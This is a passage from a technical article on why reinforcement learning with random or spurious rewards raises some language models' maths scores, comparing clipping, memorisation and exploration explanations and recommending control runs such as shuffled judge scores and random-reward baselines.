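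Such rewards seldom helped Llama or OLMo models. They also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. The weak and spurious rewards changed the score on that test by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Updates from random rewards are guaranteed to average to zero only if they are unclipped. With a clipping range of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 is no longer pushed up once it reaches 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20 per cent, so it never reaches the limit. Random rewards then reinforce whatever the policy already does most. This model most often reasoned in Python code without running it, and the share of responses that did so rose from 65 to over 90 per cent. Responses with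 code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without.

The shift to code cannot explain the whole gain. With those two accuracies held fixed, increasing the share of code from 65 to 90 per cent would raise the overall score from 49.4 to 57.6 per cent, and using code every time would raise it to 60.9. The policy reached 70.8, so at least 9.9 of the 21.4 points must have come from higher accuracy with code, without it, or both.

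*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. It uses freshly generated arithmetic problems as an uncontaminated test, and Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on it. They also report that, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

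*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping account. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal and that clipping mainly makes the policy's responses less varied. It attributes strong models' gains to their writing few wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce. This more easily explains why random rewards would do a strong model little harm than why they would improve it greatly.

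### Evidence that the starting model matters

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, using synthetic arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. In 16 paired runs, they trained two checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the responses came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. Since both checkpoints trained on the same responses, response quality cannot explain why the later one gained more.

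The instruction in the prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and give a final answer, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real test problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent.

With ordinary prompts, the checkpoint that gained most from random rewards started at 13.5 per cent and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Most of that gain came from four runs, which ended between 59 and 77.5 per cent. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points on average.

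A random walk can produce this kind of result even if it favours no direction. Suppose accuracy is a logistic function of one parameter and starts at 13.5 per cent. Moving the parameter up by 2 gives 54 per cent, and moving it down by 2 gives 2 per cent. If both moves are equally likely, average accuracy doubles to 28 per cent, because a low score has far more room to rise than to fall. This effect would be strongest where a small change in behaviour, such as stating the answer in the expected form, lets the model use ability it already has. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may only have learned a better way of producing answers. This effect explains less of the Qwen result, since that model started near 50 per cent.

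Mao and colleagues also prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, in the sense that swapping the answer key for any other would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged. This holds only if nobody uses the answer key to decide when to stop training or which run to keep. Reporting the best checkpoint of the best run reintroduces that information, because the answer key was used to select it.

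### Control runs for a training gain

These explanations may each hold for different models, and Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. All of them call for the same caution when choosing an evaluator, because a rise in test scores shows that training improved the policy but not that the evaluator's judgements caused the improvement. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with rewards assigned by coin toss.

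Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting runs with random rewards and with format-only rewards, and testing more than one model family. They also recommend using benchmarks newer than the models and checking whether a model can complete the test problems from memory. In Mao and colleagues' results for an earlier OLMo-2 checkpoint, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards raised it by 4.3. The comparison with random rewards shows that nearly all of the gain depended on the rewards being correct.

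A coin toss is a crude control for a judge with graded scores, because it changes the spread of scores and the number of ties as well as removing the information. Shuffling the judge's scores among the responses in each group keeps the group's standard deviation and ties, and removes only the link between score and response. The difference between a run with the original scores and a run with shuffled scores estimates what the judge's verdicts contributed. Random-reward runs vary widely, so the trainer needs several seeds of each kind of run and should compare their averages at a step fixed in advance.

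A control that takes less compute is to improve the untrained model's prompt. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its prompt. Even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise its score, and prompting it to reason in code raised accuracy significantly. If a better prompt recovers most of the gain from training, the policy has mainly learned to use an ability it already had.
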